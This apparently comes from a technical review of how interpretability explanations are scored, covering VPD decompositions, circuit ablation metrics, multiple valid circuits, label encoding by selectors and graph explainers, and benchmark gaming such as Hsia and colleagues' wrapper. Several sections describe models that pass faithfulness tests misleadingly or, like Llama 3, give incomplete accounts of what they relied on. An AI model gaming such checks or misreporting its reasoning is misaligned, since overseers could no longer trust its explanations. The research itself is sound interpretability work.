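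*Rounded* masks test the same thing with whole subcomponents, keeping those rated above a threshold and removing the rest. This is closer to how people use a decomposition, since an explanation usually lists the pieces involved, not fractions of them. A threshold of 0 gives a permitted mask. A threshold of 0.5 does not, because it removes all of a subcomponent rated 0.2, when the rating allows us to remove only 80% of it. A bad result at a high threshold therefore shows how much the model relies on the low-rated subcomponents, but doesn't prove the ratings wrong.

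For a *random* mask, the program draws a separate r for each subcomponent, uniformly from 0 to 1. This tests the typical permitted mask, including partial removals and mixed combinations that the other masks don't cover. The mean mask value is (1 + g)/2, so a random mask keeps, on average, half of a subcomponent rated 0.

For an *adversarial* mask, an optimiser searches for the values of r that maximise the error. In the example, it cuts the contribution of 1 to 0.2 and keeps the full −0.5, and both choices lower the output. When the importance values are the mask, the −0.5 is removed too, which partly offsets the cut. A decomposition can therefore have a small error when everything unimportant is removed together but a large error under another permitted mask.

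### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. About 28 million of the weights are in the 24 matrices they decomposed, and the rest translate between tokens and activations. They trained the subcomponents and the selector together on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number they had used to train the model.

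By the end of training, 9,972 of the 38,912 subcomponents had an average importance above one in a million, and the researchers count these as in use. At a typical token position, 205 had an importance above 0, which is about 2% of those in use, or eight or nine per matrix. For comparison, each undivided matrix can combine up to 768 independent rank-one operations.

The subcomponents are spread unevenly across the layers. The second layer has 848 in use, with about 19 active at a typical position, while the last layer has 3,472, with about 92 active. Many respond to recognisable kinds of text. One in the second layer responds to conjunctions such as "and", "or" and "but", and another to the word "it".

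Bushnaq and colleagues used *cross-entropy* to measure how well the masked models still predicted text. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. The third column below converts each cross-entropy into a typical probability for the correct token. All the masked runs leave out the Delta-component.

| Mask | Cross-entropy | Typical probability of the correct token | Pretraining compute recovered |
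|---|---|---|---|
| Target model, intact | 2.71 | 6.7% | 100% |
| Unmasked | 2.72 | 6.6% | 82.4% |
| Random | 2.84 | 5.8% | 26.9% |
| Rounded: 1 if g is above 0 | 2.94 | 5.3% | 11.8% |
| Rounded: 1 if g is above 0.1 | 2.95 | 5.2% | 11.3% |
| Importance values used as the mask | 2.99 | 5.0% | 9.4% |
| Rounded: 1 if g is above 0.5 | 3.02 | 4.9% | 8.0% |

The unmasked result shows that the subcomponents add up to something very close to the original weights. Leaving out the Delta-component costs only 0.01.

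The rounded mask with a threshold of 0 most directly tests the claim that about 205 subcomponents are enough at each position. It keeps those whole and removes nearly 10,000 others. Cross-entropy rises by 0.23, so the model still predicts text fairly well, but clearly worse than before. Raising the threshold to 0.1 increases cross-entropy by only another 0.01, so subcomponents with very low importance values contribute little. Using the importance values themselves as the mask is worse than rounding at 0, presumably because it shrinks every subcomponent with a value between 0 and 1, which rounding keeps whole.

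Random masks do better than any mask that removes all the unimportant subcomponents together, both because VPD trains on random masks and not on the rounded ones, and because a random mask removes less. It keeps about half of each subcomponent rated 0, and with thousands of subcomponents, a random draw will practically never remove nearly all of them at once. The 2.84 therefore shows that the ratings are reliable for typical partial removals, but it is not the score of a model running on 205 subcomponents per position.

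Cross-entropy is also not quite a masked reconstruction score, because it compares the masked model's predictions with the real text rather than with the target model's output. When masking happens to improve a prediction, the gain offsets some of the harm elsewhere in the average. The KL divergence, which does compare the two models, was 0.24 for random masks. That is nearly twice the 0.13 rise in cross-entropy, even though Bushnaq and colleagues measured the divergence while masking only a random selection of the matrices at a time. The set-ups differ, but the gap suggests that cross-entropy understates how much masking changes the model. Adversarial masks give much larger divergences, which depend heavily on how long the optimiser searches.

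### Pretraining compute recovered

The same results look much worse in the last column of the table, *pretraining compute recovered*. This score is the share of its training that the target model needed to predict text as well as the masked model does. With random masks, the masked model's cross-entropy is 2.84, which the target model reached after 26.9% of its training.

The figures are low because a language model learns quickly at first and slowly later. Before training, a model that gives all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability has a cross-entropy of ln(50,277), or about 10.8. The table shows that the target model reached 3.02 after 8% of its training, and that the other 92% lowered this by only 0.31. Late in training, a small rise in cross-entropy therefore cancels the gain from a large share of the training.

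We could instead measure how much of the total improvement, from 10.8 to 2.71, each masked model keeps, which is 98% with random masks and 96% with the harshest rounding. The same measurements produce the much lower scores of 26.9% and 8.0% for pretraining compute recovered. Most of the early improvement comes from learning simple things, such as which tokens are common, and a masked model can keep all of that while losing the finer abilities that a researcher may most want to explain. Pretraining compute recovered is more sensitive to losing those abilities. However, a masked model that scores 26.9% may not resemble the target model at that stage of pretraining, because masking may have removed different abilities from those the target model had yet to learn.

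The measure is too sensitive at the top of its range. The difference between 82.4% and 100% corresponds to 0.01 of cross-entropy, so a tiny change in the weights could move the score by many points. The percentages are also probably somewhat too high. Bushnaq and colleagues reduced the step size over the target model's training run, and models tend to improve as the step size falls. A shorter run that reduced the step size on a shorter schedule would probably have reached 2.84 with less than 26.9% of the computation.

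Few other results exist for comparison. Bushnaq and colleagues took the measure from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. Replacing the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with a reconstruction from a 16-million-entry dictionary recovered 10% of the pretraining compute. Bushnaq and colleagues consider their own 8% to 27% favourable because they replaced the matrices in every layer, but they caution that the comparison assumes both target models were trained about equally efficiently. GPT-4 is also far larger than their model. The top of their range comes from random masks, which keep about half of everything rated unimportant, whereas a sparse autoencoder uses only its few active entries. Masks that keep only the important subcomponents are a closer comparison,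 and they recovered between 8.0% and 11.8%.

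## When does a good score tell us something?

Suppose a procedure names the important parts without being tuned to the test, and a researcher then masks the rest and measures the error. A large error is evidence against the explanation, because running the model on the important parts alone should roughly reproduce its output. The procedure has probably missed parts that matter or named the wrong ones. A small error is weaker evidence that the explanation is right. Bushnaq and colleagues call good reconstruction necessary but not sufficient for a faithful decomposition.

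A good score isn't strictly necessary for an explanation to be correct, because a correct explanation can score badly when masking puts the model out of distribution. The error is also meaningful only alongside the number of parts kept, since keeping every part always scores perfectly. An error of 0.01 is impressive if the explanation keeps 2% of the parts, but not if it keeps 90%.

### Scoring at many sizes

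Research on *circuits* has a systematic way of handling this. A circuit is a subset of a network's internal connections that, according to its discoverers, carries out a particular task. The connections, or *edges*, run between units such as attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another. To score a circuit, researchers *ablate* (remove) everything outside it and measure how strongly the model still prefers the right answer to a wrong one. Call this preference m. The usual score is

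recovered share = (m of the circuit − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

If m is 4 for the full model, −1 with everything ablated and 3 for the circuit, the recovered share is 4/5, or 0.8. Researchers call this ratio "faithfulness", although it measures only how much of the behaviour the circuit preserves.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such methods, computes the ratio at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. The error is the area between 1 and the curve of the ratio against size. For example, the ratio might be 0 with no edges, 0.9 with 10% of them and 1 with all of them. With straight lines between these points, the area is 0.1 × (1 + 0.1)/2 + 0.9 × (0.1 + 0)/2 = 0.10. Random circuits had errors between 0.68 and 0.75 across the benchmark's tasks and models. The best method overall, which estimates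 each edge's effect from gradients, had errors between 0.00 and 0.22.

This gives all circuit sizes equal weight, which doesn't quite suit someone trying to understand circuits. A person could hope to study only those with under 1% of the edges, but these take up just a hundredth of the plot's width, so a method could do poorly on them and still have a tiny overall error.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a network to contain a known circuit, to check whether each method ranked the true edges above the others. On their scale, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A method that removes each edge in turn and measures the exact effect had the lowest reconstruction error on one task in GPT-2 (0.02), but scored only 0.28 on the known circuit. A cruder method had an error of 0.29 on GPT-2 and scored 0.78 on the known circuit. The comparison is loose because the two networks differ and the exact method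 is so slow that it ran on fewer examples, but it doesn't support the idea that methods with low error find the right edges.

### Removing the rest together, or in any combination

When everything outside an explanation is masked at once, errors can cancel, as with the two subcomponents that added and subtracted 3. For example, if parts A, B and C contribute +5, −5 and 2 to an output, the full model outputs 2, and so does C alone.

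| Parts kept | Output | Distance from 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 |
| B and C | −3 | 5 |
| A and C | 7 | 5 |

An explanation that names only C scores perfectly if we drop A and B together. If we drop only A, the output is −3.

Bushnaq and colleagues' definition of causal importance is stricter. It requires every set of parts that contains the important ones to reproduce the output. Naming only C fails because the set "B and C" contains C and gives the wrong answer, so the explanation has to include three parts instead of one.

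The looser criterion involves one masked model per input, but the stricter one covers far more masked models than anyone could run, so VPD uses random and adversarial masks.

Removing parts one at a time takes much less computation and would expose the cancelling pair, but it misses backups. If an output is the larger of two contributions and both are 5, removing either one leaves the output unchanged, and the effect appears only when both are removed. Language models contain attention heads that take over when others stop working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured how well different removals find these backup heads in GPT-2. Rankings based on removing single heads scored between 0.60 and 0.75, where 0.5 is again chance. Rankings that took account of what else was missing scored between 0.94 and 0.97 across the four replacement rules tested.

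### Why insist on every combination, and is it too much?

The main reason for the stricter criterion is that people want to combine explanations. Suppose that on a second input the model needs only part A. Combining the two explanations, "C" for the original input and "A" for the new one, gives a smaller model made of A and C. Each explanation was perfect by itself, but on the original input the combined model outputs 7 instead of 2. If the explanation of the original input had met the stricter criterion, it would also have included B, and the combined model would still output 2.

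Bushnaq and colleagues hope to build up an account of a whole network in this way, from single inputs to narrow tasks to everything the model does. Editing raises the same issue, because someone who deletes the subcomponents a model uses for biology leaves thousands of others in place. When the edited model answers a question about cooking, some of the subcomponents unimportant to that question are gone and others remain. A test that always removes all the unimportant subcomponents together provides little evidence about how the model behaves with such a mixture.

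Bushnaq and colleagues themselves argue that the criterion is too strict. A network can hold more mechanisms than it has neurons, and those not in use on an input still add a little noise to the output. For example, 500 idle mechanisms might each add 0.01 to the output while another 500 each subtract 0.01. Removing all 1,000 changes nothing because their effects cancel, but removing only the ones that subtract shifts the output by 5, as much as dropping A did. If we take the criterion literally, we therefore can't call all of these mechanisms unimportant, and we lose the short explanation.

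They propose asking which removals someone might actually perform when studying or editing the model, and on which inputs. A combination that selects 500 mechanisms by the sign of their noise on one input is unlikely to come up by accident. They also concede that the idle mechanisms are slightly involved in the output, so the short explanation is mostly, but not completely, faithful.

That seems right, but it leaves us without a sharp definition. The cancelling pair and the idle mechanisms are the same phenomenon, with two large contributions in one case and a thousand small ones in the other, and the criterion gives no threshold for separating them. The result also depends on how we choose the parts. If A and B were two pieces of one mechanism, there would be no reason to remove one without the other. Bushnaq and colleagues group their subcomponents into larger mechanisms only after training,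 so their test may be stricter than it should be. They do not know whether this causes problems in practice.

### Circuit scores change with the method of ablation

Circuit tests also need replacement values. Researchers can use zeros or averages over many prompts (*mean ablation*), but they often use the activity from a deliberately altered prompt (*resample ablation*). Whether a circuit looks good can depend on which replacement they choose.

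The most studied circuit in a language model completes sentences such as "When Ann and Bob got home, Bob handed the keys to" with "Ann". Its discoverers, working on GPT-2, measured the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong names, and reported that the circuit alone kept 87% of the full model's gap. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes. Removing individual edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and averaging over more prompts gave higher ones. In some versions of the test the circuit scored above 100%, meaning it favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did, and in others it scored below 0%, meaning it favoured the wrong name. The version closest to the discoverers' claim, with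 specific edges at specific word positions, had a median score well above 100%.

Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the score. Suppose the full model's gap is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's gaps are 3 and 2. Averaging the gaps before dividing gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Dividing before averaging gives (75% + 200%)/2, or 137.5%. The circuit's discoverers averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got much higher percentages when they divided first. Scores also varied widely from prompt to prompt, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while matching it poorly on many individual prompts.

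Another of their cases shows one reason for the differences. A circuit in a larger model recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When mean ablation replaces the whole model's activity with averages, the model names the right sport about a third of the time, which is chance. When resample ablation replaces it with activity from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, the model is right 0% of the time, because that activity pushes it towards a wrong answer. To score well under resampling, a circuit has to overcome this push as well as improve on chance, which is all that mean ablation requires.

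Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation helps to define the task. They show this with a tiny network whose weights come from a known program instead of training. One of its edges carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Resampling preserves this information and zeroing destroys it, so the circuit needs the edge only under zeroing. Earlier researchers had used zeroing to define the correct circuit and resampling to search for it, and three search methods had failed to recover it fully. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both, all three methods found the correct circuit exactly.

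So scores sometimes differ because researchers are asking different questions. A researcher who wants to include the mechanism that determines that a name should come next can use zeros, and one who takes that for granted can use averages. But a score still shouldn't depend on how many prompts went into the average, since using a larger sample isn't meant to change the question.

Later work has found the same sensitivity in newer models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models further so that a task depends on fewer edges, tested circuits for completing code documentation. Under mean ablation, the circuits in two models had an accuracy of 0, while the circuit in a third had 0.92. The paper suggests that sensitivity grows with the number of edges removed. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the choice of ablation also affected a conclusion. Circuits did slightly better on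 the kind of input they came from under resample ablation, but this advantage vanished under zero ablation and was not statistically significant under mean ablation.

Some results are less fragile. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples in its prompt to give sums that were one too high. Removing a few attention heads made it return to ordinary addition every time, whether the experimenters replaced them with zeros, averages or values matched to each prompt. That fits the suggestion in *Circuit Condensation*, because this test removes only a few heads, whereas a circuit test removes nearly everything.

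An ablation method that makes good scores easy to get isn't necessarily a good method. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that in early experiments, good scores were much easier to get with resample ablation than with mean ablation, but the resulting circuits were less complete and unsatisfying to read. Mueller and colleagues found that circuits discovered with resample ablation scored better than those discovered with mean ablation, but they expected this because they used resample ablation to score all the circuits.

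### Many explanations can have the same score

Even if everyone agrees on the ablation and the size, a perfect score doesn't show whether a different explanation could have achieved it too.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, answered this by exhaustive search. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough that they could list every possible circuit in it and test each as a network of its own. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent readings of its neurons as logical steps such as AND and OR, giving about 45,500 explanations in all. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithms' steps. They found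 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

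These numbers probably overstate the disagreement. Adding an idle connection to a circuit makes it count as a second circuit. XOR also has only four basic inputs, so most circuits of the right shape would easily get them all right. The test removes everything outside the circuit at once, so a circuit can pass even if it leaves out pairs of components whose effects cancel. The stricter criterion would presumably rule out many of the 85.

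More than one explanation can satisfy the every-combination criterion. In the backup example, where the output is the larger of two equal contributions, naming either contribution alone satisfies it. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't help, since both have one part. Méloux and colleagues likewise found that they could not single out one explanation by simplicity in their experiments, and they doubt that an entirely different explanation should be rejected for having one extra node.

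Removing the explanation and measuring the damage, as the comprehensiveness score does for text, does help with backups. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also removes the circuit itself and checks that the rest of the model then does no better than a model with everything ablated. An explanation passes this check only if it names both of the equal contributions. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found a set of attention heads that preserved a model's accuracy well when everything else was zeroed, but removing that set did much less damage than removing a rival set. The paper suggests that the set scored well because of redundancy, or because zeroing the other heads stopped them from interfering.

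Having several explanations that fit is a problem for some uses and not for others. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Any of the 85 circuits is acceptable for predicting the network's outputs, but not for editing the network, because different circuits imply that different connections are safe to cut.

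Enumeration is impossible for a language model, but researchers can repeat a decomposition from different random starting numbers and compare the results. They usually measure *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for lists at right angles. They match each piece from one run with the most similar piece from the other, then average the similarities. For VPD, the averages were 0.48 and 0.52. For transcoders, which are substitute networks that imitate a layer using a few entries from a large dictionary, the average was 0.81 when they were trained separately for each layer.

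The VPD figures are a problem for a method meant to find the target model's own mechanisms, because the target model is the same in every run. They are also hard to interpret exactly, because the scale depends on what is compared. The similarity of two rank-one matrices is the similarity of their read lists times the similarity of their write lists, so if two subcomponents have a similarity of 0.7 on each list, their overall similarity is only 0.49.

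High agreement between runs doesn't prove faithfulness either, because a training procedure can make the same mistake every time. Transcoders find similar entries from run to run, but when Bushnaq and colleagues enlarged the transcoders' dictionaries, the number of entries in use grew roughly in proportion, as broad entries split into narrower ones. VPD doesn't reliably find the same subcomponents from run to run, but the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when they varied its capacity eightfold.

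## How can training raise the score on input features without a better explanation?

Several methods that train a selector to lower the masked reconstruction error also train a second network, called a *predictor*. The predictor receives only the features that the selector keeps and has to predict the label from them. Two examples are L2X (short for "learning to explain"), which fixes the number of features the selector may keep, and INVASE, which adds a penalty for each feature kept. In similar methods for text, an extractor passes a few words of a review to a classifier. The labels can come from the data or from a target model that someone wants to explain.

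A predictor is useful because it is trained on masked inputs, whereas a target model trained on whole inputs may give odd outputs for masked ones. But the predictor also adapts to the selector's choices during training, so it can learn to infer the label from which features it receives.

### Ten bits, one of them shown

Suppose each input is ten random bits, and the label is bit 9 XOR bit 10, which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. The selector can show the predictor only one bit. Bit 9 alone doesn't help, because whatever its value, bit 10 is equally likely to match it or not. Bit 10 alone doesn't help for the same reason, and the other eight bits don't affect the label. So unless the choice of bit itself signals the label, the predictor's accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

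The selector, however, sees all ten bits and can work out the label. If it shows bit 1 whenever the label is 0 and bit 2 whenever the label is 1, the predictor only has to check which position is filled:

| Input | Bits 9 and 10 | Label | Bit shown | Its value | Predictor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0110010110 | 1, 0 | 1 | Bit 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1001101001 | 0, 1 | 1 | Bit 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0010110111 | 1, 1 | 0 | Bit 1 | 0 | 0 |
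| 1110100100 | 0, 0 | 0 | Bit 1 | 1 | 0 |

The accuracy is now 100%, although the prediction doesn't use the value of the shown bit. Someone who read these explanations would conclude that the label depends on bit 1 for some inputs and on bit 2 for others, when it depends on neither. This is *encoding*, where the information about the answer comes from which parts are kept, not from what they contain. Any two positions would work equally well, in either order, so there are 90 such codes. A second training run could therefore produce completely different explanations with the same score.

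A code can also use the bits' values. The selector could show the first bit whose value equals the label, and the predictor could repeat that value. This fails for only one of the 1,024 inputs, the one with ten 1s, because none of its bits matches the label. Here the predictor does use the value it is shown, but the explanation is just as misleading.

### Encoding in trained selectors

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves that joint training rewards such codes in general. The best solution keeps at most one feature per input if the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and every extra feature adds to the penalty. The selector works out the class and keeps the feature that stands for it, and the predictor looks up the class from that feature. The predictions are already perfect, so keeping more features would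 only increase the penalty. If the label is uncertain, the selector can pass on class probabilities instead. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels, the choice of a single pixel can stand for any of 784 different sets of probabilities.

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, consists of images of that size. Jethani and colleagues trained L2X on it with a limit of one pixel per image. L2X identified 96.0% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network given whole images. The brightness of one pixel isn't enough to distinguish ten digits, so the pixel's position must have encoded the digit. To check this, they gave the same pixels to EVAL-X, a separate network trained on randomly masked images, so it could not have learned the code. Its accuracy was 11.4%, barely better than guessing.

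They found the same pattern in chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. From ten selected regions, L2X's predictor classified 75.0% of the X-rays correctly, close to the 78.0% of a network given the whole image. The separate network classified 54.0% correctly. Two radiologists ranked the regions that four methods selected on 50 X-rays by whether those regions gave enough information for a diagnosis. L2X came last, with an average rank of 3.57.

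The results for INVASE are harder to interpret. Its accuracy on the digits fell from 93.1% to 50.3% in the same check, but it mostly kept the same pixels for every digit, so its choice of pixels could encode little about which digit was shown. Some of the fall may come from the separate network, which was trained on images with about half their pixels and may perform poorly with far fewer.

Jethani and colleagues also describe a less blatant fault. In one of their artificial data sets, each input has eleven numbers. The label depends on the first two if the eleventh is negative, and on the third to the sixth otherwise. A selector can show the relevant group and leave out the eleventh number, because the choice of group already reveals its sign. Jethani and colleagues prove that the best solution under a penalty always leaves it out. In practice, L2X included it for 24 to 62% of inputs across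 three such data sets, and INVASE for 38 to 47%. They attribute this to incomplete training in INVASE and to a limit in L2X that was loose enough to allow an extra feature.

Real data probably contain features like this. Troponin, which a damaged heart releases into the blood, can indicate whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more relevant to a patient's risk of dying. If an explanation shows only the heart scan, it includes relevant evidence but hides why the scan was relevant.

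### A definition of encoding

An accuracy of 96% from one pixel is obviously suspicious, but most cases are less clear. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a test that doesn't rely on anyone's sense of what a feature ought to reveal. Let v be a set of features, a their values and y the label. Let E be 1 if the selector shows exactly the set v, and 0 if it shows anything else. The explanation is encoding if, for some selections that really occur, y and E are still dependent once we know that the features in v have the values a. Puli and colleagues prove that this is the same as requiring two conditions together:

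P(E = 1 | values a) < 1

P(y | values a, E = 1) ≠ P(y | values a, E = 0)

The values of the shown features don't by themselves determine that the selector would show those features, and its selection gives additional information about the label.

The ten-bit code meets both conditions when the selector shows bit 1 and its value is 1. Among all inputs whose bit 1 is 1, the selector shows that bit only when the label is 0, which is half the time, so P(E = 1 | bit 1 is 1) = 0.5. Among these inputs, the probability that the label is 0 is 1 when the selector shows the bit and 0 when it doesn't. The code that shows a bit equal to the label also meets both conditions. If the selector always shows bit 9, E is always 1, so the first condition fails and the explanation is not encoding. Its 50% accuracy correctly reflects how well bit 9 predicts the label.

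A mask can reveal the class without any encoding. In the earlier example of an object on the left or right of a picture, a heatmap that highlights the object reveals the class by its position. But the highlighted pixels show the object itself, so a viewer can tell from them that the heatmap would highlight that spot, and the position adds no further information.

The definition also covers features that determine which other features matter. Puli and colleagues use three random bits, a, b and c. When c is 1, the label equals a 90% of the time, and when c is 0, it equals b 90% of the time. The selector shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never shows c. If we know only that a is 1, the probability that the label is 1 is 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5. If we also know that the selector chose to show a, the probability rises to 0.9, because we can infer that c is 1 even though the explanation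 hides it.

ROAR, which removes the important features and retrains the network, does not detect this. Once the shown bit is removed, the remaining two carry no information about the label, so the retrained network can only guess and the explanation gets the best possible score. Puli and colleagues built a version with photographs of cats and dogs, in which the label depended on one of the animals and the colour of one patch determined which. ROAR gave an explanation that left out the colour the same score, 0.69, as one that included it.

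Encoding can occur without training on a score. Puli and colleagues gave the language model Llama 3 short reviews of the form "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by a second sentence, either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". They asked it for the sentiment about the film and all the words it had based its answer on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but not the second sentence, even though changing that sentence changed which adjective it listed. This is a mild case because the adjective is real evidence, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the second sentence didn't matter.

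An explanation can avoid encoding and still be useless, such as one that always shows bit 1 in the ten-bit example. The definition of encoding also doesn't distinguish a code that carries the whole answer from one that shifts a probability slightly, so in practice we need to know how much information the selection carries. STRIPE-X, a score from the same paper, estimates this amount and subtracts it.

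### Graph networks that explain themselves

Researchers have since found the same codes in networks that process graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A *self-explaining* graph network contains an extractor, which picks out a small part of the graph, and a classifier, which uses that part to produce the answer. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) calls what these networks extract "trivial explanations", meaning parts of the graph for which the network gives the same answer as for the whole graph. Quite different classifiers can have the same trivial explanations.

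*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) gives a severe example of this. Its artificial graphs contain red and blue nodes, and the label indicates whether there are more blue nodes than red. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the label. An extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then show the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The network is then always right, but its explanations never contain a red or blue node. Azzolin and colleagues prove that five published designs can reach the lowest possible error in this way, if the extractor's ratings are all-or-nothing and every graph contains a suitable node for each class.

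They then produced such explanations on purpose by training three designs on four data sets to give correct answers while highlighting irrelevant nodes chosen in advance, such as background pixels or punctuation marks. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the explanations matched the chosen nodes almost perfectly (above 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match), and accuracy was mostly within two percentage points of normal training. The accuracy of one design, DIR, on handwritten digits rose from 41.8% to 94.7%. Its normal training was very unstable there, so the size of the gain means little, but the result suggests that encoding the answer in the choice of nodes can be easier to learn than selecting relevant nodes.

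Existing tests often failed to reject the planted explanations. On the red and blue graphs, a test that replaces everything outside the explanation with part of another graph rejected at most 3% of them. A test that deletes everything outside the explanation rejected between 12 and 32%. If the explanation is the green node, deleting the rest leaves no red or blue nodes, so blue nodes still don't outnumber red ones and the answer stays the same.

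Azzolin and colleagues' own test, EST, keeps the explanation and removes various parts of the rest of the graph, up to 50 times per graph. If any removal changes the answer, EST rejects the explanation. For example, if a graph has six red nodes and four blue ones, removing three of the red nodes is enough to change the answer. The test is close to requiring that every set of parts containing the important ones reproduce the output. EST rejected about half of the planted explanations on the red and blue graphs, and at least 94% on the digits and on a set of molecules. It can also reject a good explanation if the network handles an unusual graph badly.

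Finally, they trained the networks without planting anything:

| Design and data | What the explanations highlighted | Accuracy | Rejected by EST |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMGNN, red and blue nodes | Green and violet nodes | 98.9% | 86.8% |
| SMGNN, handwritten digits | Background | 86.8% | 99.5% |
| DIR, film reviews | Punctuation and common words | 82.5% | 49.5% |
| GSAT, handwritten digits | The digit | 94.7% | 2.4% |
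| GSAT, film reviews | The whole graph | 84.0% | 0.0% |

Misleading explanations therefore arise in ordinary training, though not always. Azzolin and colleagues chose settings that favour small explanations, and for DIR on film reviews they cut the share of nodes kept from 60% to 10%. The results show that strong pressure for short explanations can produce misleading ones, but not how often this happens with the usual settings. The last row shows a limit of EST, which accepts any explanation that contains the relevant nodes, even if it also contains many irrelevant ones.

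### Changing the target model

Training can also raise the score by changing the target model while the explanations stay the same. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) improved scores on sufficiency and comprehensiveness this way. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being useful once people optimise it.

Their method depends on the fact that a few words pulled out of a review, or a review with holes in it, look different from a whole review. They trained a second network, a *case detector*, to distinguish whole texts, rationales alone, and texts without their rationales. For the last two, it also has to say which label the original text received, so a task with two labels has five cases. They then wrapped the detector around the target model:

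- For a whole text, the wrapped model returns the original model's output.
- For a rationale alone, it gives the predicted label a probability of 1.
- For a text without its rationale, it gives the predicted label a probability of 0.

Suppose the model gives a review a 0.7 probability of being positive, and 0.4 when the rationale is removed. Comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The wrapper changes the 0.4 to 0, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, the highest value possible. When given only the rationale, the wrapper outputs 1, so sufficiency becomes 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, the lowest possible value, and lower is better. The prediction for the whole review is still 0.7, and the explanation still contains the same words.

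The rationales in the experiments were the top-rated 10% of the words. BoolQ is a collection of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The table uses DeYoung and colleagues' sign for sufficiency, which Hsia and colleagues reverse, so lower is better:

| Data and explanation method | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sufficiency, original | Sufficiency, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
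| Film reviews, attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Film reviews, LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| BoolQ, Integrated Gradients | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| BoolQ, LIME | 0.09 | 0.73 | −0.08 | −0.26 |

Sufficiency had less room to improve. On film reviews, the original model was on average 85.8% confident when it saw only the rationale and 77.7% confident when the rationale was removed. The models' performance on whole texts did not change on either collection. On some others it fell by about a point, because the detector occasionally misclassified a whole text as masked. On a collection of reading-comprehension questions, even randomly chosen words had a comprehensiveness of 0.75 with the wrapper, compared with 0.31 for words chosen by LIME without the wrapper.

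People use the scores to learn how a model handles ordinary text, and on ordinary text the wrapped model and the original are the same. They differ only on inputs that the test alone produces. The scores do describe the wrapped model correctly, since its output collapses when the rationale is missing, but that collapse happens only on those test inputs.

Few developers would build such a wrapper by accident, but including either score in the target model's training loss would reward the same behaviour, which is high confidence on extracts and low confidence on the text left after they are removed. Training can shift the scores even when developers don't intend to game them, as Hase and colleagues' training on masked texts did. Hsia and colleagues also found ways to score well on EVAL-X with explanations that encode the label.

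### Searching for the best score

A researcher can search directly for the explanation with the best score, without training any model. Zhou and Shah (2022) call a score that allows this *solvable* in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*. This search is possible because computing the score takes only the input, the explanation and the target model, all of which are available to whoever produces the explanation. Tests of ordinary predictions, by contrast, use correct labels that the model doesn't have.

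Zhou and Shah maximise comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, averaged over rationales of every length. An explanation here is a ranking of the words. Their film-review sentences average 19 words, and 19 words have about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ possible rankings, so Zhou and Shah use *beam search*, which builds the ranking from the top. It tries each word in first place and keeps the best candidates. It then tries every remaining word in second place after each of them, keeps the best again, and continues down the ranking. It can score partial rankings because each new word adds a term to the score that depends only on the words ranked so far. With 100 candidates kept at each step, the search scores fewer than 16,000 partial rankings of a 19-word sentence.

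| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

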